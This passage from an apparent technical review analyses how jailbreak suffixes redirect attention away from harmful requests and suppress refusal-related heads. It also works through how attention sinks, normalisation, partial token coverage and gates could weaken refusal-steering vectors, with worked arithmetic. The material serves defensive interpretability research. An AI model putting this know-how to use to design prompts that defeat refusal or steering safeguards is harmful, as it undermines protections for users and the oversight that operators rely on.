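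Text placed before the request can also change the activations at the request's tokens. The attention rate does not measure this change, which may matter because a head could attend to the request as much as it would without the added text and still copy less evidence of harm from it.

The attention rate also treats all heads alike. Most heads have little to do with refusal, so a fall in the median could come mainly from them. Arditi and colleagues studied the heads that matter most for refusal, but with only one suffix. Hu and colleagues tested many attacks but didn't focus on those heads. The two results are consistent, though neither fully makes up for the other's limits. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) gives some qualitative support for a targeted effect. Its averaged attention maps for three chat models show jailbreak prompts changing attention in particular places rather than disrupting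 it throughout.

### Heads that support refusal through where they attend

If redirection stops a model from refusing, refusal must depend on some heads attending to the right tokens. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified such heads by their attention patterns. They studied Qwen3 4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers or leave the reasoning section empty. The model gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15.4% with reasoning off.

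At the start of the answer, attention head 16 in layer 10 attended mainly to the marker for the assistant's turn when reasoning was on, and to the empty reasoning section when it was off. Yan and colleagues found other heads with the same pattern, mostly in lower layers. Removing them weakened a signal of refusal in the model's activations more than removing random heads did.

These heads attend to an empty section of the template rather than the request, which makes sense if earlier layers have already carried evidence of harm to the template tokens. Attention to the request, which Hu and colleagues measured, is therefore only one part of the process that leads to refusal. A prompt could leave that attention unchanged and still disrupt a later step.

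Other studies identify important heads by switching them off. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), zeroing three "safety heads" in Llama 2 7B raised the attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 16% to 34%, while zeroing three random heads left it at 15.6%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also concludes that refusal depends on a small subset of heads, which successful jailbreaks often bypass or suppress. According to *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), some heads in reasoning models instead suppress refusal, and weakening 3% of them brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%.

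But *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that no single head is necessary for refusal. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, switching off each of the 336 heads in turn never reduced refusal. In Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, switching off attention one layer at a time substantially reduced refusal only in the first layer, where it also made the output less coherent.

The conflict may arise because switching off a head removes its contribution, and the other heads can often make up for the loss. A redirected head still contributes, but its output changes. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing heads that attend to safety instructions barely affected refusal, while redirecting the attention of the layers that contain them often led to compliance.

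Yin, Han and Li (2026) provide more evidence in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* that a wrong signal does more damage than a missing one. They compared how strongly each head contributed to the refusal direction on plain harmful requests and on successful jailbreaks of the same requests. Under attack, 21 heads in Llama 3 8B and 20 in Llama 2 7B contributed much less. More than 60% of these heads were in the first four layers.

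Yin and colleagues then imitated the attack's effect on requests that the models normally refused. They pushed these heads' outputs away from refusal rather than zeroing them. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2, while doing it to about 20 random heads raised it to only 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. The intervention changed the heads' outputs but not their attention weights, so it shows that suppressing these heads is enough to stop refusal, but not that redirected attention suppresses them in a real attack.

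### Lost attention or harmful content

Knockout gives the best evidence that these attacks depend causally on where the model attends. It changes only attention weights, and almost all suffix attacks fail when it stops the final template tokens from attending to the suffix. Hijacking Suppression and Attention Sharpening, two defences that adjust attention weights, also reduce attack success.

It remains unclear whether jailbreak suffixes work because the request loses attention or because the suffix gains it. If refusal fails only because attention no longer carries forward evidence of harm, a steering vector might replace that evidence, but if the model also copies content from the suffix that opposes refusal, the vector has to overcome that as well.

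Yin and colleagues came closest to separating the two. They divided each head's contribution to refusal among the tokens of the prompt:

contribution of a token = attention weight × (its value's push towards refusal − the harmless average) / (standard deviation on harmless prompts)

A token's value determines whether it contributes positively or negatively, but its contribution is close to zero if it receives little attention.

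In successful attacks, the request's own tokens contributed little, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The jailbreak text contributed much more, with a median of about −1.5 in the heads that the attacks suppressed and about +1.5 in a second group of heads, mostly in middle layers. The second group signalled refusal more strongly under attack than for the plain request.

So attending to the jailbreak text can strengthen or weaken the evidence for refusal, depending on the head. When Yin and colleagues weakened the second group of heads, the overall strength of the safety signal in the middle layers fell by 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2, so these heads supply part of the signal that survives an attack, and other components must supply the rest.

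Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those that succeeded where the plain request had failed, which left 176 pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. Because they excluded failed attacks, they can't show that suppression of these heads distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

Training experiments haven't settled the question either. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep the same attention weights when distracting or manipulative text surrounds a request. Averaged over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, this reduced jailbreaks more than the other kinds of training they tried. But it beat training that kept the residual stream the same by less than the margin of error. The training could also change the heads' value matrices, so the result doesn't show that stable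 attention caused the reduction.

### Other attacks and larger models

Hu and colleagues' results show that redirection isn't limited to optimised suffixes, since it also occurs with rewritten prompts and example conversations. It also appears in reasoning models, where Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, report that attention to a harmful request and the refusal signal both weaken as unrelated reasoning grows longer. But the extreme dominance that Ben-Tov and colleagues found may be specific to suffixes, since hand-written jailbreaks showed much less of it.

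For some attacks, attention doesn't explain success. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) tested jailbreaks in which an image contains harmful text next to other pictures. One possible explanation was that the pictures compete with the text for attention. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the text received 39% to 47% of the attention to the image, above the 25% that an even spread would give it. This share hardly changed between versions of the attack, so it couldn't explain why some versions worked better than others. In Gemma 3 4B, the share stayed close to 25%.

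Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues also looked at Llama 3 70B, but found so few successful attacks that they treat the result as supplementary. Measuring attention requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models, so it is largely unknown whether prompts redirect attention in the same way in those models.

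Some jailbreaks may not need to hide the request from the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* examined one that acts on the start of the reply. This jailbreak cut Phi-3-medium's refusal rate from 100% to 15%, although the model's activations still clearly marked the requests as harmful.

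## When a change of attention leaves the steered signal intact

If an operator adds the same steering vector to the value of every token, an attention head writes the same amount of that vector wherever it attends. A jailbreak suffix can draw most of the head's attention away from a harmful request, but this only changes what else the head copies.

### Why the attention weights cancel

Suppose a head gives token j the attention weight aⱼ and copies the value vⱼ from it. Adding a vector v to every value changes the head's weighted sum to:

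a₁(v₁ + v) + … + aₙ(vₙ + v) = (a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ) + (a₁ + … + aₙ)v

The first bracket is what the head would have copied without steering. The second is the sum of the attention weights, which softmax makes equal to one, so the steered term is exactly v. Moving weight between tokens changes the first bracket but not the second.

For example, suppose an attention head at the last token of a prompt divides its attention between the request, the chat template and a suffix, whose tokens carry 4, 0 and 1 units of evidence of harm, respectively. Steering adds 2 units to every value.

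| | Weight on request, template, suffix | Output without steering | Output with steering | Steered term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before redirection | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| After redirection | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2 |

The last output, for example, is 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.0. Redirection lowers the output by 1.5 with or without steering, because the head copies less evidence from the request, but steering still adds the full 2 units.

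Torop and colleagues prove the general result as Proposition 1 of *DISCO*. They let the operator steer a head's queries, keys and values at once, with any vectors, and show that the head's new output is:

new output = (original values, averaged with the new attention weights) + αv

Here α is the strength of the value steering. The new attention weights depend on the query steering. If the operator adds a vector q to the queries with strength β, the ratio between the weights on any two tokens i and j becomes:

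new aᵢ/aⱼ = old aᵢ/aⱼ × exp(β q · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d)

An exponent of −2 reduces a ratio of 6 to 0.81, so attention can change a lot while the value term stays at αv.

In the proposition, the operator moves the attention. But the proof that the value term survives requires only that the attention weights sum to one, so it also applies when a jailbreak prompt moves the attention, although Torop and colleagues didn't study jailbreaks.

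Query steering has no such protection, because its effect comes entirely from differences between keys, and the keys depend on the text. A query-steering vector lost most of its effect on truthfulness when Luo and colleagues removed from it the directions that account for just 20% of the variation among keys. A prompt that changes the keys could presumably weaken query steering too.

The result for values holds at every position, including the first token, which can attend only to itself. Each position's residual stream gains the same vector, so that vector is again present at every token the next layer's heads can attend to. This is exact only for the part of the signal that passes directly from head to head, because the MLPs are nonlinear and what they add can differ between positions.

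### What the result assumes

Four conditions have to hold:

- The operator adds the same vector, at the same strength, at every position.
- Every token that the head can attend to carries the vector, including the suffix, the template markers and the reply so far.
- The attention weights sum to one.
- Nothing rescales the vector between the point where it enters the model and the value.

Softmax guarantees that the weights sum to one. If they summed to 0.7 instead, the head would write 0.7v.

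When an operator steers the residual stream, the model normalises each token's activation before attention, so some tokens can end up with more of the vector than others. Adding the vector directly to the values, or to the input to attention after normalisation, avoids this rescaling. Torop and colleagues show in a second proposition that, with difference-of-means vectors, steering the normalised input has the same effect on every head as steering its queries and values with equal strength. This may change the attention weights, but the value term remains constant.

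This kind of steering also works well in practice. It raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's score for power-seeking to 2.91 on the four-point scale, close to the 2.98 that Torop and colleagues got by steering values alone.

The result also holds with positional encoding. Many models encode position by rotating each token's query and key, and Torop and colleagues say their arguments need only minor changes to include this. The value term needs no change because, as *Knowledge Packs* (2026) points out, models do not rotate values.

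Editing keys is riskier. Adding one vector to every key before the rotation makes that vector point in different directions at different positions, so its effect on the attention weights no longer cancels exactly. *Knowledge Packs* steered a model by editing the keys and values stored for earlier tokens. Editing both at a strength of 1 cut the coherence of the model's output to 27%, after which the study edited only the values.

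Equal strength at every position is a common choice but not a universal one. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that earlier methods either steer a single position or use one strength wherever they steer, and it proposes a separate strength for each token. The steered term is then:

(a₁α₁ + … + aₙαₙ)v

The head writes v multiplied by the attention-weighted average of the strengths. If the strengths are 3 on the request, 2 on the template and 1 on the suffix, redirection lowers this average from 2.5 to 1.5 under the attention weights in the table. The prompt therefore partly controls how much of the vector the head writes.

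The steered term can shrink without the head reading less of the wanted direction. One method in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) moves an activation to a fixed target only if it lies on the misaligned side of a boundary, so a token already on the aligned side receives no steering. Drawing attention to such a token shrinks the steered term, but the token already had some of what steering would have added.

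### When only some tokens carry the vector

Steering only some positions amounts to setting the strength to zero everywhere else. The steered term is then:

(total attention weight on the steered tokens) × v

In the example, suppose the operator adds 2 units to the value of each request token and nothing to the others. Before redirection, the request has 0.6 of the attention, so the head writes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 units of the steering signal. After redirection, the request has 0.1, so the head writes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units. The suffix removes five sixths of the steering signal without changing the vector, its strength or any steered value.

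| | Steered term before | Steered term after | Total output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token steered | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Only the request steered | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The number of steered tokens is a poor guide to this share, because heads often concentrate their attention on a few tokens. Luo and colleagues measured attention on maths, reasoning and instruction-following tasks, and found that fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention in texts averaging about 250 tokens. An operator could therefore steer nine tenths of a text's tokens and still miss the ones that receive most of a head's attention.

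Could the operator make up for the missing tokens with a stronger vector? Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out how much stronger it would have to be. To replace steering of strength λ on a set of tokens S with steering on just one of them, token j, the required strength is:

β = λ × (attention weight on all of S) / (attention weight on j)

If S is two tokens with attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, steering only the first requires a strength of 4λ to match steering both at λ. Zhu and Zhu tested this formula against actual attention outputs in OLMo 3 7B on 100 harmful requests, trying to reproduce the effect of steering 128 positions by steering one. Of the strengths they tried, the formula's came closest on average.

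The formula is useful for a known prompt, but a jailbreak changes the attention weights it depends on. Suppose an operator tests the model on plain requests and sets the steering strength to 4λ because the steered token receives 0.25 of the attention. If a suffix then lowers that weight to 0.05, the steered term falls from λv to 0.2λv. The operator would have to adjust the strength for each prompt, or choose one high enough for the worst case and oversteer on all the others.

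### Which tokens operators steer

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four choices from earlier research: all prompt tokens, the last prompt token, all generated tokens, or every token in the prompt and the reply. An operator could also steer only the request. These choices differ in how easily a suffix placed after the request can draw attention away from the steered tokens:

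| Steered tokens | Does the suffix carry the vector? | Can the suffix draw attention away from steered tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, prompt and reply | Yes | No |
| All prompt tokens | Yes | No |
| Request only | No | Yes |
| Last prompt token only | No | Yes |
| Generated tokens only | No | Yes |

Cheng and colleagues steered every token in their refusal experiments, which satisfies the coverage condition throughout. The suffix tokens therefore carry the refusal vector too, even when the suffix dominates the attention output. If a head's attention shifts from the request to the suffix, the head still writes as much of its steering value vector as before, apart from the effects of normalisation.

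Steering all prompt tokens gives the same protection at the last position of the prompt, since every token that position can attend to carries the vector. The share of attention on steered tokens then falls as the reply grows, because reply tokens are unsteered and also attend to one another. If half of a reply token's attention goes to the prompt, its heads write 0.5v. A prompt suffix that draws another 0.3 of that attention away from the reply strengthens the steered term to 0.8v.

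If the operator steers only the request, the suffix can still draw attention away from it. Steering only the request would also be hard to do reliably, because both come in the same user message and the operator would have to work out where the suffix begins. Steering the whole message avoids both problems.

Coming after the suffix doesn't protect the last prompt token, because heads at that position and in the reply can attend to either the suffix or that token. Generated tokens aren't protected either, since they can attend back to the suffix at the expense of one another. Steering only generated tokens also comes too late to affect the first word of the reply, which the model chooses at the last position of the prompt.

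In these cases the suffix can weaken only the part of the signal that attention heads carry from other tokens. A vector added to the residual stream at a position still directly reaches the MLPs at that position.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) describes a method without this direct route. After the model has processed the prompt, the method changes the stored keys and values of one late prompt token in every layer. The model then generates its reply without further steering, so the edit affects the reply only through attention to that token. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 74.3% to 79.3%, though accuracy on school mathematics fell from 68.5% to 67.2%. For safety steering, such a method would depend heavily on later tokens continuing to attend to the edited one.

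Operators nevertheless have a reason to steer fewer tokens. Belitsky and colleagues argue that the effects of repeated steering can build up across layers and over a reply, and make the text worse. Zhu and Zhu tested this trade-off on four models. In many cases, steering only one or five tokens, starting at the last prompt token, kept much of the control of continuous steering and did less damage to general ability. In one example, OLMo 3 7B, steered only at the last prompt token, began its reply to a request for drug synthesis steps with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

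Their safety test used requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, and did not measure the effect of suffixes that redirect attention. Their "full steering" also begins at the last prompt token, leaving the earlier prompt tokens unsteered. An operator who used either version would lose the guarantee that comes from steering every token.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* provides indirect evidence that the steered signal depends on the share of attention that reaches it. For a Gemma model, the maximum steering strength was 3 when steering every token and 5 when steering all prompt tokens, but 50 when steering only the last prompt token or only generated tokens. For a Llama model, the corresponding maximums were 3, 5, 80 and 80. Narrower coverage would require stronger steering if the signal depends on attention in this way. The evidence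 is only indirect because the study set these maximums for its own experiments.

### What changing the keys adds

With partial coverage, the steered signal depends on how much attention the steered tokens receive. An operator can influence that as well, by changing their keys. Adding a vector r to a token's residual stream changes both its value and its key, and the new key changes the token's attention score by some amount c. If the steered tokens all have the same c and together held a share w of the attention, their new share is:

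w′ = weᶜ / (1 − w + weᶜ)

Suppose a suffix has cut the steered tokens' share, w, to 0.1. Raising their scores by c = 2.6 would bring w back to 0.6. But c can also be negative, and c = -1 would cut w further, to about 0.04. When every token carries the vector, w is 1 whatever c is.

Zhu and Zhu use this control over attention to make steering imitate a prompt. They compare two ways of changing a head's output: appending a token p, such as part of a safety instruction, to the input, and adding a vector r to the last existing token, t. They state in Theorem 1 that some r gives exactly the same output as the added token, provided that some direction changes the attention score of t without changing its value.

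The proof builds r in two steps. The first sets the value of t to the average of the values of t and p, weighted by the attention each would receive. The second adjusts r along the direction that leaves this value unchanged, until t receives as much attention as t and p would have received together. The steered token then contributes exactly what the pair would have.

For example, let the exponentials of the scores be 1 for t, 3 for p and 4 in total for all other tokens. The value of t is 0, the value of p is 4, and the others average 1. With the extra token, the head writes:

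(1 × 0 + 3 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2

Steering gives t a value of 3 and raises its exponential from 1 to 4. The head then writes (4 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 8, which is also 2. Changing the value to 3 without changing the key would give only (1 × 3 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.4. With the key unchanged, the value would have to be 6 for the head to write 2.

This match holds for the query the operator used to construct r. Zhu and Zhu show that it also holds under some changes to the query, and that the error grows at most in proportion to how far the query moves outside the permitted set. A jailbreak suffix can change the query, because the template tokens after the suffix attend to it and carry its influence into later layers. The key change that raised a token's share of attention on a plain request might then raise it less, or lower it.

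The theorem also covers only one head in one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed, and it leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. A real steering vector has to work for all the heads in a layer at once, and Zhu and Zhu construct a case in which each of two heads has a suitable r but no single r works for both. In OLMo 3 7B, with normalisation and positional encoding included, the error was very small for queries inside the permitted set and grew as queries moved away from it, as the theory predicts.

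Even if the match were exact, a prompt could still redirect attention away from the steered token, because steering would reproduce the effect of a prompt token, which itself depends on attention. In the example, t receives half the attention after steering. If a suffix adds tokens whose exponentials total 24, t's share falls from 4/8 to 4/32, or one eighth. The original pair of tokens would have lost the same amount.

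## How normalisation and attention sinks can weaken the steered signal

When an operator adds a steering vector to the residual stream, every token receives the same amount of it. But the model rescales each token's activations before its attention heads read them, and this leaves far less of the vector in tokens with very large activations than in others. In most language models, the first token is one of these, and it is also the token that attention heads most often attend to. A prompt that moved even more attention onto it would weaken the steered signal.

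### Dividing by a token's size

The Llama models and many later ones, including Qwen and Mistral, apply root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation before every attention layer and MLP. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe it, the model divides a token's activation h by its size:

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of entries in h. If h is (1, 7), the squares average 25, so the size is 5 and the normalised activation is (0.2, 1.4). An activation of (10, 70) has size 50 and gives the same result, because normalisation keeps an activation's direction and discards its size. The model then multiplies the normalised activation by the learned vector γ, as in the formula for the steering value vector.

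Suppose an operator adds αs to every token, and let rⱼ be the size of token j afterwards. The model divides everything at that token by rⱼ, including the steering vector, so a head's value calculation receives only αs/rⱼ. Adding up the tokens in proportion to their attention weights gives:

steered term = α × (a₁/r₁ + … + aₙ/rₙ) × svv(s)

The sum in brackets is the attention-weighted average of 1/size across the tokens. If all the tokens have the same size r, the sum equals 1/r whatever the attention weights are, so redirecting attention has no effect. If the sizes differ, moving attention from smaller tokens to larger ones shrinks the steered term.

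Cheng and colleagues derive the same split in an appendix. Their derivation scales the steering value vector by a coefficient that depends on the input, and multiplying out their matrices gives the sum above. The coefficient did not affect the words they decoded, because the logit lens ranks tokens by the vector's direction.

The steering vector is part of rⱼ, which limits what extra strength can achieve. Suppose a token's activation and the steering vector both have size 1 and are at right angles. At α = 1 their combined size is 1.41, so the normalised token contains 0.71 of the vector and 0.71 of its own content. At α = 3 the combined size is 3.16, and the token contains 0.95 of the vector and 0.32 of its own content. Tripling the strength therefore increases the steered part by only a third and removes more than half of the token's content, which may include evidence of harm. If the token's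 activation has size 100, tripling the strength triples the steered part, but only from 0.01 to 0.03.

Two studies of other questions support this arithmetic. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) derives that a small training update changes an activation's normalised direction less when the activation is larger. The same algebra applies to a steering vector. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) tested the effect in models that generate video. One huge entry in a token's activation raises the normalisation divisor, which shrinks the token's other entries. Enlarging the huge entry progressively weakened what the layers wrote at that token, and erasing it had the opposite effect.

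### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much attention but contributes little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models.

The usual explanation is that softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant to the current one. If the head spread its attention over irrelevant tokens, it would copy their content. It can avoid this by putting its spare attention on a token with a value close to zero, so that it writes almost nothing.

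Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, express this as a kind of volume control:

head output ≈ (1 − a_sink) × (average value of the other tokens)

The average weights the other tokens' values by their attention weights, rescaled to sum to one. A head that gives the sink 30% of its attention adds 70% of this average to its output, and a head that gives the sink 95% adds 5%.

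The value at the sink has to be small for this to work. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove an upper limit for a head that gives one token at least 1 − ε of its attention and writes an output no larger than δ:

size of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

V is the size of the largest value in the text. If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its output is at most 0.1, and V is 1, then the sink's value can be no larger than 0.16.

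Measurements agree with this account. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value was close to zero in several models with ordinary attention, and that setting it to exactly zero barely affected performance. *OScaR* (2026) found that, in several text models, the tokens with exceptionally small values were exactly the sink tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the other tokens' values have similar sizes within each head, and that only the sink needs separate treatment.

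A small value can still matter. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that in language models that also handle sound and images, sink values have a consistent structure and act as a shared bias on every token's output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a robot-control model whose start token has the high attention and small value of a sink. Setting that value to zero raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another.

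In large vision models, Fesser and colleagues found one group of sinks with values less than a fifth of the ordinary size, and another with values of ordinary size that passed shared content to the rest of the image. A high attention weight on a sink therefore isn't enough to show that a head is inactive.

### Why the sink is so large

The sink's value is small because the head's learned value matrix maps the sink to almost nothing, not because of normalisation, which gives the sink the same overall size as any other token. Normalisation does shrink the steering vector at the sink, because the sink is very large before normalisation.

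Its size comes from massive activations, a few entries that can be thousands of times larger than usual. Sun and colleagues traced how they arise. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it the same way in every prompt. This turns its activation towards a direction that one or two early MLPs amplify strongly. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the huge entries remain until layers near the end of the model cancel them. Some full stops and newlines develop massive activations in the same way, since early heads at those tokens attend mostly to the token itself.

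The process depends far more on a token's position than on its meaning. In Qwen 3 8B, 99.93% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. These activations appeared at layer 7 of 36 and disappeared only in the last two layers. Cheng and colleagues added their refusal vector to this model at layer 20, so the first token already had massive activations at that point.

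*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the growth in the smaller Qwen 3 4B. Layer 7 made the first token's vector hundreds or thousands of times larger than the other tokens' vectors, and that vector's size and direction then stayed almost the same across layers and inputs.

Normalisation makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities close to 1 between different tokens of this kind, although the tokens had differed before the amplification. The few huge entries dominate the normalised vector and leave almost nothing of the rest, including any steering vector added to the token.

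Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see which design choices produce massive activations and which produce sinks. The table shows the largest activation in some of these models and the sink ratio, which measures how widespread sinks are. The last column is calculated from the largest activation. Each token in these models has 4,096 entries, so a token with an entry of 3,818 has a size of at least 3,818/√4,096, or about 60.

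| Model | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Token's size, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design | 3,818 | 46.0% | 60 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 520 | 44.7% | 8 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 202 | 4.5% | 3 |
| Standard design, trained to predict only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 601 |

Attention sinks and massive activations can occur separately, and residual-stream steering loses the most strength when a model has both. A token with massive activations weakens steering little if few heads attend to it, and a sink with activations of ordinary size receives as much of the steering vector as any other token.

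### When a head turns to the sink

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that after steering every ordinary token has size 1 and the sink has size 100, and that full strength means what a head would write if every token had size 1. A head with 30% of its attention on the sink writes:

0.70/1 + 0.30/100 = 0.703 of full strength

If a prompt raises the sink's share to 95%, the head writes:

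0.05/1 + 0.95/100 = 0.060 of full strength

The steered term has fallen by more than 90%, although the operator added the same vector to every token. The loss depends on the sink's size:

| Size of the sink | Steered term, 30% on the sink | Steered term, 95% on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.738 | 0.169 |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.060 |

A sink larger than 100 would make little further difference, because even at 100 nearly all of the remaining signal comes from the ordinary tokens.

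The same shift also cuts the weight on the ordinary tokens from 0.70 to 0.05, so the head loses most of what it was copying from the request. In effect, the prompt has weakened the head's entire output. If the prompt instead moved attention to a suffix with value vectors of ordinary size, the head would lose only the request's content.

How much this would weaken refusal depends on how many heads shift their attention to the sink. Cheng and colleagues' ablations roughly approximate the case where every head does so. Removing the steering value vectors from every head cancelled about half the effect of steering, but it left in place the other content that heads copied from the prompt. A head that shifted its attention to the sink would lose that content too. The MLPs would still receive the vector directly, since the activation at the position where the reply begins is normally of ordinary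 size.

Redirection can also strengthen the signal. Heads give the sink a large share of their attention on plain prompts, so the steered term is often well below full strength before any attack. If a head normally gives the sink 60% of its attention, the steered term is 0.406. A suffix that takes half of the sink's share lowers that share to 30% and raises the steered term to 0.703. Predicting the effect on steering therefore requires knowing how much attention the sink gained or lost, as well as how much the request lost.

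### Where the operator adds the vector

Adding a vector v directly to a head's values avoids this scaling, so a head with 95% of its attention on the sink still writes v in full. Steering the normalised input also avoids it. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that existing methods differ on this point. Most of those it cites steer the raw activations, and at least one steers the normalised ones.

But this protection may have a drawback. A head that attends to the sink to write nothing now writes v at full strength, so value steering prevents it from switching off. In a similar test on vision models, Fesser and colleagues found that setting a sink's near-zero value to exactly zero had little effect on the model's final representation of the image, but giving the sink an ordinary value disrupted that representation. An operator could limit the damage by steering only selected heads, as Torop and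 colleagues did.

An operator could keep steering the residual stream and even out the steered term by adding the vector in proportion to each token's size. But in the example, this would mean adding about 100 times as much at the sink, which could change the direction that makes the token work as a sink. Models may not tolerate that well. When Shi and colleagues masked the first token's whole input to attention from layer 7 onwards in a fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.8% to 27.7%. Masking between 10% and 70% of that input's entries slightly improved the score.

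### Learned sinks and attention gates

Some newer models no longer need the first token as a sink. OpenAI's GPT-OSS gives each head a learned number that acts as an extra score in the softmax but has no value attached. Fu and colleagues write the attention weights as:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) + exp(sink))

With an attention sink, the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, so adding the same steering vector v to every real token's value makes the head write only part of v. If the exponentials of the real tokens' scores total 4 and the sink's exponential is 1, the weights on real tokens sum to 4/5 and the head writes 0.8v. If a prompt lowers the real tokens' total to 0.25, their weights sum to 0.25/1.25 and the head writes 0.2v, because the lost attention has moved to the sink rather than to other tokens in the text.

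A suffix that draws attention to itself would tend to strengthen the steered signal, because its tokens carry the steering vector v and take attention from the learned sink as well as from the request. Suppose the exponentials of the suffix tokens total 15, those of the other real tokens total 4, and the sink contributes 1. The weights on real tokens then sum to 19/20, and the head writes 0.95v.

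DeepSeek-V4 also has a learned sink, but Fu and colleagues note that its first token can still receive substantial attention. A vector added to its residual stream could therefore lose strength both because the weights on real tokens sum to less than one and because the first token may be large.

Gated attention, used in Qwen3-Next and the later Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, takes another approach. Each head computes its output as usual and then multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1:

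G = σ(xW)

The vector x is the activation at the current token, W is learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An input of 2 gives a gate of 0.88, and an input of −2 gives 0.12. If the operator adds v to every value, the head now writes Gv.

In a model with gated attention, a prompt could weaken steering without moving any attention to a sink, but it would have to change the current token's activation. Redirecting attention in an early layer could do this, because it changes what the heads write to the residual stream, from which later layers compute their gates. Steering the residual stream also changes this activation, so the steering vector can open or close the gates that control it. Adding the vector after the gate would avoid this problem.

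Gates solve part of the original problem. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, per-channel gates that depended on the current activation removed most of the sinks and massive activations, while fixed gates left the sink ratio at about 42%. A suitable gate should therefore make token sizes more even, so that residual-stream steering depends less on attention weights and more on the gate.

### Normalising what attention writes

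One of Cheng and colleagues' three models belongs to the Gemma 2 family, which normalises the combined output of each layer's attention heads before adding it to the residual stream. Their derivation includes this case. The extra step rescales the coefficient of every steering value vector and multiplies the vector by a second set of learned weights.

The combined output therefore has a fixed size before those weights apply, and the steered signal shares it with everything else the heads write. Suppose the steered part has length 15 and the rest has length 20, at right angles. Their combined length is 25, so the steered part makes up 15/25, or 0.60, of the normalised output. If a prompt increases the rest to 36 while the heads write the same amount of the steering vector, the combined length becomes 39 and the steered part falls to 15/39, or 0.38, of the normalised output.

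This could happen without a sink if the heads copied more content from other tokens, and adding the vector to the values wouldn't prevent it. Adversarial suffixes may have this effect in Gemma 2 2B, where they supply much of the attention output in the upper layers. But the dominance score measures a suffix's share of the output, and that share can rise while the total stays the same or falls. For the total to grow, the suffix's content must be larger than the content it replaces.

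Output normalisation can also protect the signal. If a prompt drives every head in a layer towards the sink and their combined output shrinks to a tenth of its usual size without changing direction, normalisation restores it. The steered part ends up weaker only if it shrinks more than the rest of the output. To weaken the signal in a model like Gemma, a prompt would therefore have to suppress the heads that write refusal while leaving other heads in the same layer active.

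### Whether prompts can move safety heads into the sink

No published study appears to have tested whether a prompt can weaken steering by pushing the heads that matter for refusal into an attention sink. The possibility follows from the mathematics of normalisation and from measurements of sinks in ordinary use.

A prompt would have few ways to use the attention sink to weaken the steered signal. In a chat model, the first token usually comes before anything the user writes, so the causal mask prevents the user's text from changing that token's key, value or size. The prompt can only change the queries of later tokens and the keys that compete with the sink.

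Documented suffixes appear to work differently. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that effective suffixes draw attention to themselves and contribute much of the heads' output. A token with a value near zero could not contribute so much, so these suffixes aren't acting as sinks of that kind. Their knockout test also suggests this, but the sink could still play a role, because a suffix could change the template tokens' queries in early layers and so make some heads attend to the first token in later layers. Hu and colleagues measured how much attention the request lost under three kinds of attack, and some of that attention could have gone to the sink.

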